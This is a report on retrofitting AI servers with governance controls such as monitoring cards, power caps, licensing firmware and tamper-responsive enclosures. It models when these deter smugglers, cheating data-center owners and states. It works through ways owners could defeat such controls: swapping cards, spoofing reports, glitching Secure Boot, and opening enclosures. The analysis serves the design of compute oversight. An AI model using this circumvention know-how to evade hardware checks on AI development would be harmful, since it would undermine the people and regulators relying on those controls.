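# Which adversaries server-level AI governance retrofits could deter

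## What server-level retrofits are and what they can control

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the data-center graphics processor, or GPU. A frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. A handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. That concentration has led researchers and governments to consider using the hardware to check or enforce compliance with rules about AI development.

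Some proposals would add governance controls to servers that customers have already bought and deployed. These controls are called off-die retrofits because they sit outside the accelerator's own silicon. A retrofit could be new software on the small computer that manages the server, a different network card, a cap on electrical power, or a sealed box around the whole machine. Whoever holds the server can usually remove the control, and most of the debate about retrofits is over how much that matters.

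### Inside an eight-accelerator server

The DGX B200 is a fairly typical machine of the kind. NVIDIA, which makes it, lists eight B200 accelerators with 1,440 GB of memory among them, two Intel host processors, two switch chips that connect the accelerators to one another, and a set of storage drives. From the silicon outward, the parts of such a server are these:

| Part | What it does | Can the owner replace it without touching the accelerator? |
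|---|---|---|
| Die | Does the arithmetic | No |
| Package | Joins the die to stacks of fast memory that hold the model while it runs | No |
| Module | Carries one package and regulates its power | No |
| Baseboard | Carries the eight modules and the switch chips between them | Only by moving the modules to another board |
| Host processor | Runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators | Yes |
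| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Monitors the server and can restart it or cut its power | Yes, easily if it sits on a plug-in module |
| Network card or data processing unit (DPU) | Carries traffic in and out; a DPU can also inspect, log or block it | Usually |
| Power supply | Feeds the server from the building's supply | Yes |
| Enclosure | Holds and covers the parts | Yes |
| Rack | Holds several servers, with network switches and sometimes shared power shelves | Yes |

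NVIDIA's DGX B200 manual treats the GPU tray and the motherboard tray as separate assemblies, and the boundary that matters for retrofits is roughly between them. That boundary can shift from one generation to the next. For example, the server maker Supermicro describes the eight network cards in its B300 system as integrated, which presumably makes them harder to swap than cards in slots.

The BMC is a small separate computer with its own network port, and it keeps running when the main machine is off. On NVIDIA's newer DGX B300, it provides a remote keyboard and screen and supports Redfish and IPMI, two standard interfaces for managing servers remotely. Operators normally reach it over a separate network from the one that carries customers' work. An agent on the BMC could therefore read the server's power draw or switch the server off without help from the operating system. However, the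 BMC is poorly placed to monitor what the accelerators are computing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how AI developers could make checkable promises about their hardware, note that the BMC is off the main data path, so an attacker may find its readings easier to fake. They still consider it a good candidate for replacement. An industry standard called DC-SCM puts the management controller on a plug-in module, which an operator can replace while keeping the motherboard.

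DPUs look more promising because they handle traffic directly, but which traffic a DPU can monitor depends on the wiring. In NVIDIA's deployment guide for the DGX B200, the DPUs carry storage and management traffic, while eight other ports carry the traffic between servers working on one job. The guide also runs the DPUs in a mode that makes them behave as ordinary network adapters. An operator would have to change both the wiring and the mode to monitor a large training run with the DPUs. Traffic among the eight accelerators inside one server never reaches a network card, because it goes through the switch chips, at up to 14.4 terabytes a second.

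Petrie and Aarne nonetheless rate the network card highly. This card, which links accelerators in different servers, sits on the main data path and can read accelerator memory directly. Large customers already replace it. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks.

An ordinary server enclosure is sheet metal and screws. For governance purposes, it would have to show that someone had opened it, or disable the accelerators when someone did. Sealed hardware of the second kind exists, though at a much smaller scale. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US certification for cryptographic hardware, all from IBM or Private Machines. Such designs would need to fit around AI hardware and let its heat out, which is difficult when a single accelerator draws about 1,000 watts. The sealed boundary could go around one chip,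 a tray or a whole rack, but a larger boundary encloses more parts that a technician may need to reach.

### Firmware, keys and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a component such as a BMC, a network card or the accelerator itself. Manufacturers commonly sign it with a secret key, and the device holds the matching public key. A device with Secure Boot uses the public key to check the signature and runs only firmware that passes. This makes it hard for an owner to load a tampered version, but it also prevents a regulator or an outside developer from adding a control to signed firmware without the manufacturer's help.

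A root of trust is the part of a device that all later security checks assume is correct. It is typically a small block of hardware with a secret key and some start-up code that nobody can rewrite. If an attacker gets past it, the later checks offer little protection. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on Secure Boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the device checks the firmware's signature. A device without protection against this can accept the bad firmware.

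Attestation builds on the root of trust. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and a remote verifier checks the signature and compares the software with a list of approved versions. The verifier normally sends a fresh random number with each request so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. A valid attestation from a BMC is evidence about the BMC, but it does not show which accelerators are in the server or what they are doing unless some technical dependence, usually called binding, ties them to the BMC.

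According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), traditional computing already uses many of the components that hardware governance would need. Research is still needed to adapt them to AI and to protect them from people who want to get around the restrictions.

### Record, report, limit, disable

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that surveys of the field sort hardware proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For server add-ons, it is more useful to sort by what the device does. It can record what happens, report it to an outsider, limit what the server can do, or disable the server. These functions need help from quite different people.

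A power meter is about the simplest recorder. An existing prototype of the scheme that Petrie and Aarne propose takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. These readings could help identify the type of workload and are difficult to falsify without physically modifying the machine. The chip designer does not have to do anything, but the owner has to let someone install the meter and must not tamper with it afterwards.

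Reporting means giving someone outside the building evidence they can trust. EQTY Lab, a company working on records of how developers train their models, has designed a way to do this mostly in software. Security keys in the host processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software first loaded, and a session key then signs any later code and data. An auditor who gets the detailed logs can check them against the signatures. The design is only partly off-die because it relies on a key inside the accelerator, but it requires no change to the chip. The processor and accelerator makers must provide the keys, and the developer must hand over the logs. Petrie and Aarne point out that the developer could still run another job with different software and no logging.

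A power cap is the obvious example of a limit, since the feature already exists and NVIDIA's manual for the DGX B200 has a chapter on managing it. An accelerator runs more slowly when it gets less power than it would otherwise draw. Operators can set a cap for their own reasons without anyone's permission. To make a cap constrain the operator, the server maker would have to write and sign BMC firmware that accepts the setting only when it is authorized with someone else's key.

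Disabling mechanisms usually work by requiring a licence. Petrie and Aarne describe modified accelerator firmware that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. An off-die version would run the same check on the BMC, which can already cut the server's power and would do so when the licence expired. This version would need someone to issue the licences, the server maker to sign the firmware, and the owner to keep that BMC in place. The accelerator version would be harder to remove, but only the chip designer could supply it.

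The first two functions are closer to practice than the others. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* cites the finding that enforcement mechanisms in particular remain largely policy proposals, without designs an engineer could build.

### Why retrofit at all

Controls inside the chip would be better than server-level retrofits in almost every technical respect. Signals that never leave the die, for example, are much harder for an attacker to interfere with. But nobody can redesign a chip that is already in a customer's rack, and a new design takes years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts active work. *Embedded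 Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which argues for building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator, acknowledges the same delay.

Even the longer figure covers only frontier AI. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and chips stay in wide use after that.

The stock of unmodified hardware is large. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them NVIDIA's. That would fill 2.5 million eight-chip servers, although many of the chips are in machines of other sizes. Because some chips are far more powerful than others, Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By that measure, about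 20.2 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of March 2026, assuming a three-month lag between sale and installation. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts operating capacity at about 16 million H100-equivalents with a lag of one quarter and 12 million with a lag of two. The sales figures are themselves estimates and leave out retirements, which Epoch AI expects to have only a small effect (*AI Chip Sales*).

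All of these numbers are already old. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year. If that pace held after March, a rough extrapolation puts the December 2026 stock near 40 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, each year spent waiting for new chips adds more unmodified hardware than the whole stock at the start of that year.

Cost limits what anyone could attach to so many machines. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would start to find an added cost significantly burdensome at 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, or at 5% where regulation required it. For eight H100s at their 2022 release price of $34,000 each, 2% is about $5,400, which would cover a small device but probably not a sealed, liquid-cooled enclosure. However, a retrofit program could reach most AI computing capacity by persuading five companies. By Epoch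 AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025.

Whether an installed retrofit achieves anything depends on who holds the server. Cloud operators hold a large share of the installed machines, run other people's work on them, and want to prove to customers or regulators that they follow the rules. Smugglers and resellers hold hardware briefly, in transit or between owners, and want to deliver it working to a buyer barred by export rules. A cheating data-center owner holds servers that someone else monitors and wants to run forbidden work on them while appearing to comply. A state that seizes a data center holds the building and everything in it, perhaps including the staff, and wants the computing power whether or not anyone is watching.

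## Preventing, deterring, delaying and detecting misuse

Suppose a data-center owner has agreed to keep a monitoring card in every server. The card, a DPU, logs network traffic and sends a signed report to an outside verifier every hour. A technician then shuts down a server, replaces the card with an ordinary network card and restarts the machine. Whether the retrofit has failed depends on whether the verifier wanted it to prevent, deter, delay or detect misuse.

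A control prevents misuse if the owner cannot get around it with the skills, money and time available, so the same control may stop one owner but not another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* similarly defines "tamper-proof" measures as those that make tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. The monitoring card does not prevent misuse, because the accelerators run just as well with an ordinary network card. It would do so only if a binding made the accelerators depend on the card and the technician could not break that binding.

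A control deters misuse if the owner could go ahead but decides not to because of the cost or risk the control adds. The card did not deter this owner. It may have deterred others, but an owner who considers cheating and decides against it leaves no record, so deterrence is hard to measure. Deterrence also depends on what the owner believes, so a hidden sensor that can catch cheating will not deter an owner who has no idea it might exist.

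Delay means the owner succeeds later than they would have without the control. If swapping a card takes 15 minutes, 1,000 servers would need 250 hours of work, or about three days for ten technicians, which is very little compared with a training run that lasts months. Delay is mainly useful when someone else can act in the meantime. For example, a three-day delay would help if an inspector could arrive within two days, but not if the inspector needed a week to get a visa.

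Detection means that someone who can respond learns of the misuse soon enough, and with enough confidence, to act. Here the hourly reports stop, so the verifier should notice quickly. But a missing report could also mean a broken card, a network fault or a routine repair. If 2% of 10,000 cards failed each year, the verifier would have to investigate about four false alarms a week from card failures alone. If the technician keeps the old card running in a spare machine, the reports might not stop at all.

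A single device can have some of these effects and not others. A paper seal makes tampering evident but does not delay it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls an enclosure that deletes its own keys when opened "tamper-respondent". If the monitoring card had such an enclosure, the technician could not extract its keys to sign false reports, but the accelerators would keep working.

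### Denial and punishment

The theory of deterrence comes largely from Cold War military strategy. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to combine discouraging an attack with defending against one, which strategists had tended to treat separately. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, places the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment in the same body of theory. Denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or too expensive or difficult to carry out, while punishment does so by making detection and a penalty likely enough.

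Denial has the advantage of overlapping with defense. A strong enclosure may deter an owner from trying to open it, and it still hinders an owner who tries. A threatened fine gives no such protection once the owner has decided to risk it.

Retrofits can contribute to deterrence by both denial and punishment. A monitoring card can make misuse more likely to be detected, and a binding can make the card harder to get around. But someone else has to impose the punishment, whether by fining the owner, cancelling a contract or refusing to sell them chips. A verifier with no way to penalize anyone would have to rely on denial, even if its sensors were excellent.

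*Deterrence theory*, an online reference article, gives a standard way to combine these considerations. A threat deters an attacker if the probability that the defender carries it out, multiplied by the attacker's resulting loss, is greater than the probability that the attack succeeds multiplied by the attacker's benefit from success.

The economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offense if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. The expected utility of the offense is:

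EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offense, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into how much the person values it. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive. Becker notes that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could raise p close to 1, set f above the gain and reduce offenses almost at will. But police, courts and prisons cost money, so governments accept some crime.

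This equation assumes that convicted offenders keep Y, with the punishment subtracted from it. That fits some offenses, but a smuggler never collects the profit if customs seizes the chips, so the condition for deterring that smuggler is somewhat different.

### The condition for deterring a profit-seeker

Consider a middleman who is deciding whether to divert a consignment of servers to a forbidden buyer. With probability p, the authorities detect the diversion, seize the servers and impose a penalty L. With probability 1 − p, the servers arrive and the middleman earns a gain G. In both cases the middleman has already paid c to get around whatever control was on the servers. The expected profit is:

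(1 − p)G − pL − c

If refusing the job earns nothing, the control deters a middleman who cares only about average profit when this expression is below zero. Rearranging gives:

pL + c > (1 − p)G

The left side is what the middleman expects to lose, and the right side is what they expect to gain. Solving for p gives the probability of detection and penalty that deterrence requires:

p > (G − c) / (G + L)

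If the gain is $10 million, the penalty is $10 million and circumvention costs $0.5 million, p must be above 9.5/20, or 47.5%. At exactly 47.5%, the middleman expects to lose $5.25 million ($4.75 million in penalties plus the $0.5 million) and to gain the same amount (52.5% of $10 million).

The threshold is demanding because p covers every step from the first alarm to the final penalty. If a retrofit detected 95% of diversions and the authorities followed through on half of those, the overall probability p would be 47.5%, and the middleman would be indifferent.

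In theory, a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. If the chance of detection, p, were only 10%, the penalty, L, would have to exceed $85 million. Becker shows that this approach looks attractive to a government because catching offenders is expensive, and a rarer but harsher punishment deters them equally well if they respond only to the average punishment. But nobody can collect $85 million from a shell company that has no money.

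Becker also discusses the common view among judges that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, which holds in his model only if offenders like risk. In the smuggling example it holds even for someone neutral about risk, because detection takes away the gain as well as triggering the penalty. At the threshold, a 10% rise in the penalty L costs the middleman $0.475 million on average, while a 10% rise in the probability of detection p costs $0.95 million.

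The middleman may also be able to reduce p, the chance of detection, by spending more. Suppose p is 50% and circumvention costs $0.5 million, so the job loses $0.5 million on average. If another $1 million spent on forged records and dummy servers cut p to 30%, the same job would make $2.5 million on average. A control therefore has to satisfy the condition at every level of effort the middleman might choose, not just the cheapest.

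Detection rates from cooperative tests may not hold against operators who disguise their workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software for recognizing AI training reached 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but nobody has systematically tested it against such operators.

### When penalties fail or a bypass is reusable

The example changes a lot if part of the penalty disappears. China has a long history of smuggling US technology. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that this smuggling has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. The table keeps G at $10 million and c at $0.5 million.

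| What the authorities can do after detection | Required p |
|---|---|
| Seize the servers and collect the full $10 million | Above 47.5% |
| Seize the servers and collect half the penalty | Above 63.3% |
| Seize the servers but collect no penalty | Above 95% |
| Collect the full penalty, but too late to take back the gain | Above 95% |
| Neither take back the gain nor collect a penalty | No value is high enough |

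In the last row, the condition no longer includes p, so better sensors would not help. Only c > G would deter the middleman, which is pure denial. L also depends on who paid for the servers. The middleman in the example is trading with the buyer's money. A middleman who had bought the servers would lose the purchase price whenever customs seized them, and that loss counts towards L even if no court gets involved.

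The circumvention cost per consignment falls if the middleman pays it once and reuses the result. In the original example this makes little difference, because the cost was only $0.5 million. Spreading it over ten consignments raises the required probability from 47.5% to 49.75%.

Reusing a bypass does much more damage when the control relies on denial. If an elaborate binding cost $8 million to break, a 10% chance of detection and penalty would be enough deterrence for a single consignment. But if the same bypass worked on 20 consignments, the cost would fall to $0.4 million each and the required probability would rise to 48%. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, says that state hackers similarly maintain reusable capabilities, so one more attack costs them far less than developing the capability did.

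Detection can limit reuse if one failure exposes the method. Suppose the middleman keeps going until the authorities catch one consignment, after which the bypass is worthless. The expected number of attempts is 1/p, so an initial cost F works out at pF per attempt. If there are no other circumvention costs, deterrence requires:

p > G / (G + L + F)

With F at $8 million, this is 35.7%, which is better for the authorities than 48% but still far above 10%. The authorities would have to learn how the bypass worked and change the remaining servers before the next shipment.

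It therefore makes sense to separate the cost of inventing a bypass from the cost of applying it to each machine. Ansari argues that even a state would find it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Removing an off-die card also takes work on every server, but that work is cheap. A firmware bypass might be expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to copy. Varying the designs would help, since a method that defeated one design would work on only a fraction of the hardware.

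### Covert and open breaches

A violator needs a covert breach to stay hidden but accepts that others will see an open one. The owner with the monitoring cards could breach the agreement covertly by replacing the cards and keeping the old ones reporting from a spare machine, or openly by telling the verifier that the agreement is over and throwing the cards away.

Fairly cheap controls can deter a covert breach, because tamper evidence raises the probability of detection, p. A numbered seal that takes two seconds to cut may still be a serious obstacle if the owner cannot replace it and an inspector will look at it.

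An owner who breaches openly accepts that detection is certain (p = 1) and expects to keep the gain anyway, so deterrence requires L + c > G. A better seal or a more sensitive meter does not change any of these terms. A penalty the owner cannot avoid, a binding that is expensive to break, or enough delay for someone to intervene might help. Detection is still useful as an alarm, but only if someone responds.

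Off-die devices are particularly weak against covert breaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that methods that observe a chip from outside have to infer its behavior from external measurements or from people, which leaves room for circumvention and imprecision. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts on existing hardware. The system requires physical security, including guards, access controls and inspections, to ensure that the devices are correctly wired and installed. In the example, the guards would probably do more than the card to stop the technician, but they would need to answer to someone other than the owner.

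A breach can also start covertly and become open. An owner who trains a forbidden model needs secrecy only until training is finished and copies exist elsewhere. If training takes three months and an inspector checks the seals once a year, the evidence will probably come too late to stop it. A copied model, unlike a shipment of servers, is very hard to confiscate, so the owner may keep the gain even after paying a penalty. The fourth row of the table covers this case, with a required probability of 95%.

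Ansari proposes different standards for different adversaries. For commercial actors and well-resourced non-state groups, circumvention should cost more than compliance. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. The standard for states seems right for one that wants to cheat secretly while remaining in a treaty, but it gives much less protection against one that is willing to leave.

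### Two scales of adversary

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report on building controls into AI chips and associated hardware, distinguishes three operating contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

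The three contexts help in choosing controls. CNAS says, for example, that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. But the contexts are ranked as if attackers who spend more also hide less, so none of them describes an owner who openly throws the cards away at almost no expense. This gap matters less for a control inside a chip, which is expensive to defeat even openly, than for a removable card, where removing it openly is a cheap and obvious attack.

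RAND's scale measures capability instead. It has five levels of operational capacity, abbreviated OC, for operations that try to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions and apply them to the theft of research know-how:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
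|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, including legal cover |
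| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These levels are much more concrete than the CNAS contexts, so a designer could test a sealed enclosure against a team with an OC3 budget. However, they provide little information about motive. In the smuggling example, if p were 10%, the middleman would spend up to $8 million on circumvention, close to the OC4 budget. The value of the consignment therefore affects how capable an attacker the designer should expect, although the money would not give a smuggler OC4 skills or a government's protection.

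The RAND scale does not describe a lawful owner well. Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it, and RAND lists direct physical access to sensitive systems as a form of attack that outsiders have to accomplish. An owner with a $1,000 budget already has that access, and can also practice on spare servers and describe this work as maintenance. The CNAS definition of an adversary covers companies evading regulations, but its three contexts do not account for these advantages or for the owner's ability to refuse entry to inspectors.

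The nearest match on the RAND scale for an attacker who owns the servers is the OC3 insider, who has good access and relatively few resources. But an insider has to hide from the organization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several kinds of attack feasible even at OC1, mainly because these attacks exploit the defender's human and process failures. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI organizations to carry out themselves, so when the owner is the attacker, the attacker hires the guards, runs the cameras and keeps the maintenance records.

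## The argument that a removable control cannot constrain an owner

The obvious objection to an off-die retrofit is that the owner can take it off. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The owner has physical access to the server, with nobody supervising.
2. The accelerator works without the control.
3. Removing the control costs little beside the accelerator's value.
4. Nobody notices the removal, or nobody punishes it.

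If all four premises are true of an owner, the retrofit makes no difference to what that owner can get away with, but it may still deter or stop an owner for whom any one of them is false. Most of the premises match terms in the deterrence condition from the smuggling example. A server that stops working without its control is worth less, which lowers the gain G. A control that is hard to remove raises the circumvention cost c. Whether anyone notices and punishes the removal determines p and L.

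The argument also depends on the owner wanting to remove the control. A cloud operator who installed monitoring cards to win a government contract could pull them out in an afternoon, but would probably lose the contract.

### Unsupervised physical access

The argument assumes that the adversary has physical access to the servers. This is plainly true of a smuggler with servers in a warehouse and of a state whose soldiers hold the building, and it is normally true of a data-center owner. But a cloud customer reaches the machines only over a network, so a card that the cloud operator could remove in minutes may be quite a strong control on the operator's customers.

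Existing security features suit the cloud customer much better than the owner. Ansari, drawing on RAND research, notes that NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for multi-tenant clouds and they do not protect the accelerator itself from physical attack.

The best reply to the premise is that an owner can give up unsupervised access without giving up the servers. Outside guards could control the doors, or cameras could cover every rack. Petrie and Aarne point out that data centers typically have cameras already, and that the sealed boundary could in principle be an entire data center. But cameras help only if the owner cannot doctor the footage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends the tamper-proof cameras used in nuclear inspections as the ideal, but they are not commercially available. The paper suggests an off-the-shelf model with built-in security hardware,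 but could not confirm that it stamps its images with a time and place.

Supervisors would also have to deal with many legitimate visits. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Not every interruption requires a technician to open a server, but a data center of that size would soon have to drop a rule against opening servers, so supervisors would have to watch the repairs.

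The owner's employees provide some supervision, since any of them might reveal cheating. Petrie and Aarne expect this risk to limit a company's cheating to a small number of trusted staff. However, they mention that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, so a company may be able to involve more people than this limit suggests. They think a state could involve hundreds of people in a covert operation.

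### Whether the accelerator works without the control

The argument holds at present. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed logging or hardware-level oversight. An inspector therefore could not use the accelerator's own records to check whether it had been running without its monitoring card. In *Lights Out*, a study of BMC security, Moore (2026) describes five connections between the BMC and the main machine and reports that neither end authenticates the other. The main machine would probably accept a substitute BMC.

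A binding would make the premise false only if the control supplied something the accelerator needs and the owner had no other source of it. Electrical power meets the first condition but not the second, because an owner can replace a governed power supply with an ordinary one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a detailed proposal for binding a control to an AI chip, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass through, encrypt and sign what leaves, and optionally enforce rules on what the AI chip does. An owner who wanted to use the AI chip without the guarantee processor would have to open the enclosure.

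Manufacturers could build all this into new accelerators. In their technical report in the FlexHEG series, Petrie and Aarne also consider adding it to old ones. They concede that an attacker may find a retrofitted guarantee processor easier to separate from the accelerator, so they propose retrofitting the enclosure as well and discuss several techniques that could tie the parts together.

In one design, each network card encrypts the data it sends and gives the key only to approved cards, so a server without an approved card cannot take part in the cluster's work. But this mainly works if the other servers keep their cards. If the owner replaced every card with an ordinary one, the accelerators could presumably exchange unencrypted data as before.

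Putting the card and the accelerators in one enclosure would close that gap but reduce performance somewhat. Ansari calls it an open engineering question how much performance would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne give order-of-magnitude estimates that encryption alone would use about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3% for the fast links between accelerators, and 11% for traffic to memory. A boundary around a whole server would therefore need much less encryption than a boundary around each die.

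Accelerator firmware that requires regular licences is also a binding, and it needs no enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls this the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch. The accelerator would need rollback protection, which makes it reject firmware older than a stored version number, or the owner could reinstall the previous version. The owner would also have to install the update, which a cloud operator might do to show good faith but a smuggler with 500 accelerators would not.

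An enclosure can also hold a secret that the accelerator needs. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret key from measurements of a physical object, such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the wall changes the measurements and destroys the key. If the accelerator's firmware is encrypted so that only this key can decrypt it, an accelerator taken out of its enclosure will not start.

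Petrie and Aarne note two problems with this. Generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks, so the enclosure would also need active sensors. A sophisticated attacker would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to unlock every accelerator, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The second problem looks worse for a retrofit, because owners of older accelerators may already have working firmware.

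The most drastic option is an enclosure that destroys the accelerator when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would send a damaging voltage into the chip, which they consider suitable for retrofits because the die stays the same. There is no secret to leak, since the owner can replace a wrecked accelerator only by buying another.

| Binding added after sale | What the accelerator loses without the control | Who has to help | How an owner could get around it |
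|---|---|---|---|
| Network cards that encrypt traffic | Contact with servers that still have the cards | Card maker and owner | Replace every card in the cluster |
| Firmware that needs a licence | Permission to run | Chip designer and owner | Refuse the update or exploit a flaw in it |
| Firmware locked with the enclosure's key | Software it needs to start | Chip designer, enclosure maker and owner | Obtain one unlocked copy |
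| Enclosure that destroys the accelerator | The accelerator itself | Enclosure maker and owner | Get past the sensors |

The third column lists the owner in every row, so binding after sale requires the owner to cooperate at least once, after which they may be unable to change their mind. That could work well for an owner who is willing to commit today but might be tempted to break the commitment next year, but it does nothing about hardware already held by someone who will never cooperate.

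Nobody has deployed a retrofit of this kind on AI servers. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that deployment could be possible in one to three years. They thought a complete third-party version would cost $10 million to $100 million and might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

There is also a case against relying on the accelerator at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that using the same chips to run workloads and to verify them creates a conflict, because tightening the security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip. It predicts that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair. A hardware security expert interviewed for the paper discussed hardware security modules, which are built specifically to protect keys,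 and said that the security community had broken every one it had obtained. A binding that depends on the accelerator's firmware would inherit that firmware's weaknesses.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the accelerators alone. It proposes putting taps on all the wires that carry information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint and have a privacy-preserving facility test it for compliance. A gateway device removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. The design uses passive optical splitters, so the two sides do not have to agree on a processor they both trust.

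Under this scheme, the accelerators would still run with the taps removed, but a cheating owner would have no secret way to get the results out. That restriction is sensible because a model that nobody outside can use or copy has limited value. The scheme is also cheaper to build than FlexHEG. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a relatively small amount for parts. However, the taps cover only the wires they are on. An employee could carry a storage drive out of the building, and an owner willing to break the agreement openly could disconnect the taps.

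The premise that accelerators work without their controls currently holds for all four adversaries. A good binding could make it false for a cheating data-center owner who had already accepted it, or for smugglers and states that obtained servers with the binding in place.

### What removal costs

Pulling out an unbound card and replacing it is cheap. If a technician earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes, and the replacement card costs $2,000, the total is $2,025, or about 0.7% of the $272,000 that eight H100s cost at their 2022 price.

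The cost is harder to estimate when a binding or an enclosure forces the attacker to work on the circuit boards. China's repair businesses for restricted NVIDIA accelerators give some idea of who has the skill and what they charge. US authorities banned the sale of the H100 to China in September 2022, before its launch. By July 2025, about a dozen small companies there offered to repair advanced NVIDIA chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they mostly fixed H100s.

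The Decoder reports that one repair company, which had spent 15 years fixing gaming GPUs, moved into AI chips in late 2024 and now services up to 500 a month. It tests them in an area with 256 servers that imitates data-center conditions. Another company repairs up to 200 a month for about 10% of the original price. Shilov reports in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* that one firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, or 4 to 8% of an H100's 2022 price. The workshops replace fans and diagnose faults in memory and circuit boards. Shilov infers that they can probably also replace small components and resolder a GPU's package.

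This is good evidence that people outside government laboratories can work on these accelerators routinely and at a modest price, but weaker evidence that they could defeat a purpose-built enclosure. A repairer's mistake usually ruins an accelerator that was already broken, whereas someone opening a destructive enclosure risks a working server.

The risk of destroying accelerators could easily cost more than the labor. Suppose opening an enclosure around eight H100s costs as much as eight repairs, or $11,200 to $22,400. If one attempt in ten destroys all eight accelerators, the attacker loses another $27,200 per server on average, and removal costs 14 to 18% of the hardware's value instead of 0.7%. If half the attempts destroyed them, that average loss would be $136,000. A determined attacker would practice first, so the failure rate would probably fall as they opened more servers.

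Honest owners would bear some of this risk too. If 0.1% of enclosures went off by mistake each year, an owner with 10,000 such servers would lose ten of them, containing $2.7 million worth of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their design goals, but a cloud operator would want to see the actual rate before putting explosive-style protection around its most expensive equipment.

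### Attacks on firmware and attestation

An owner who can change the control's software or forge its reports may not have to remove the device, because it can stay in place and appear to work normally.

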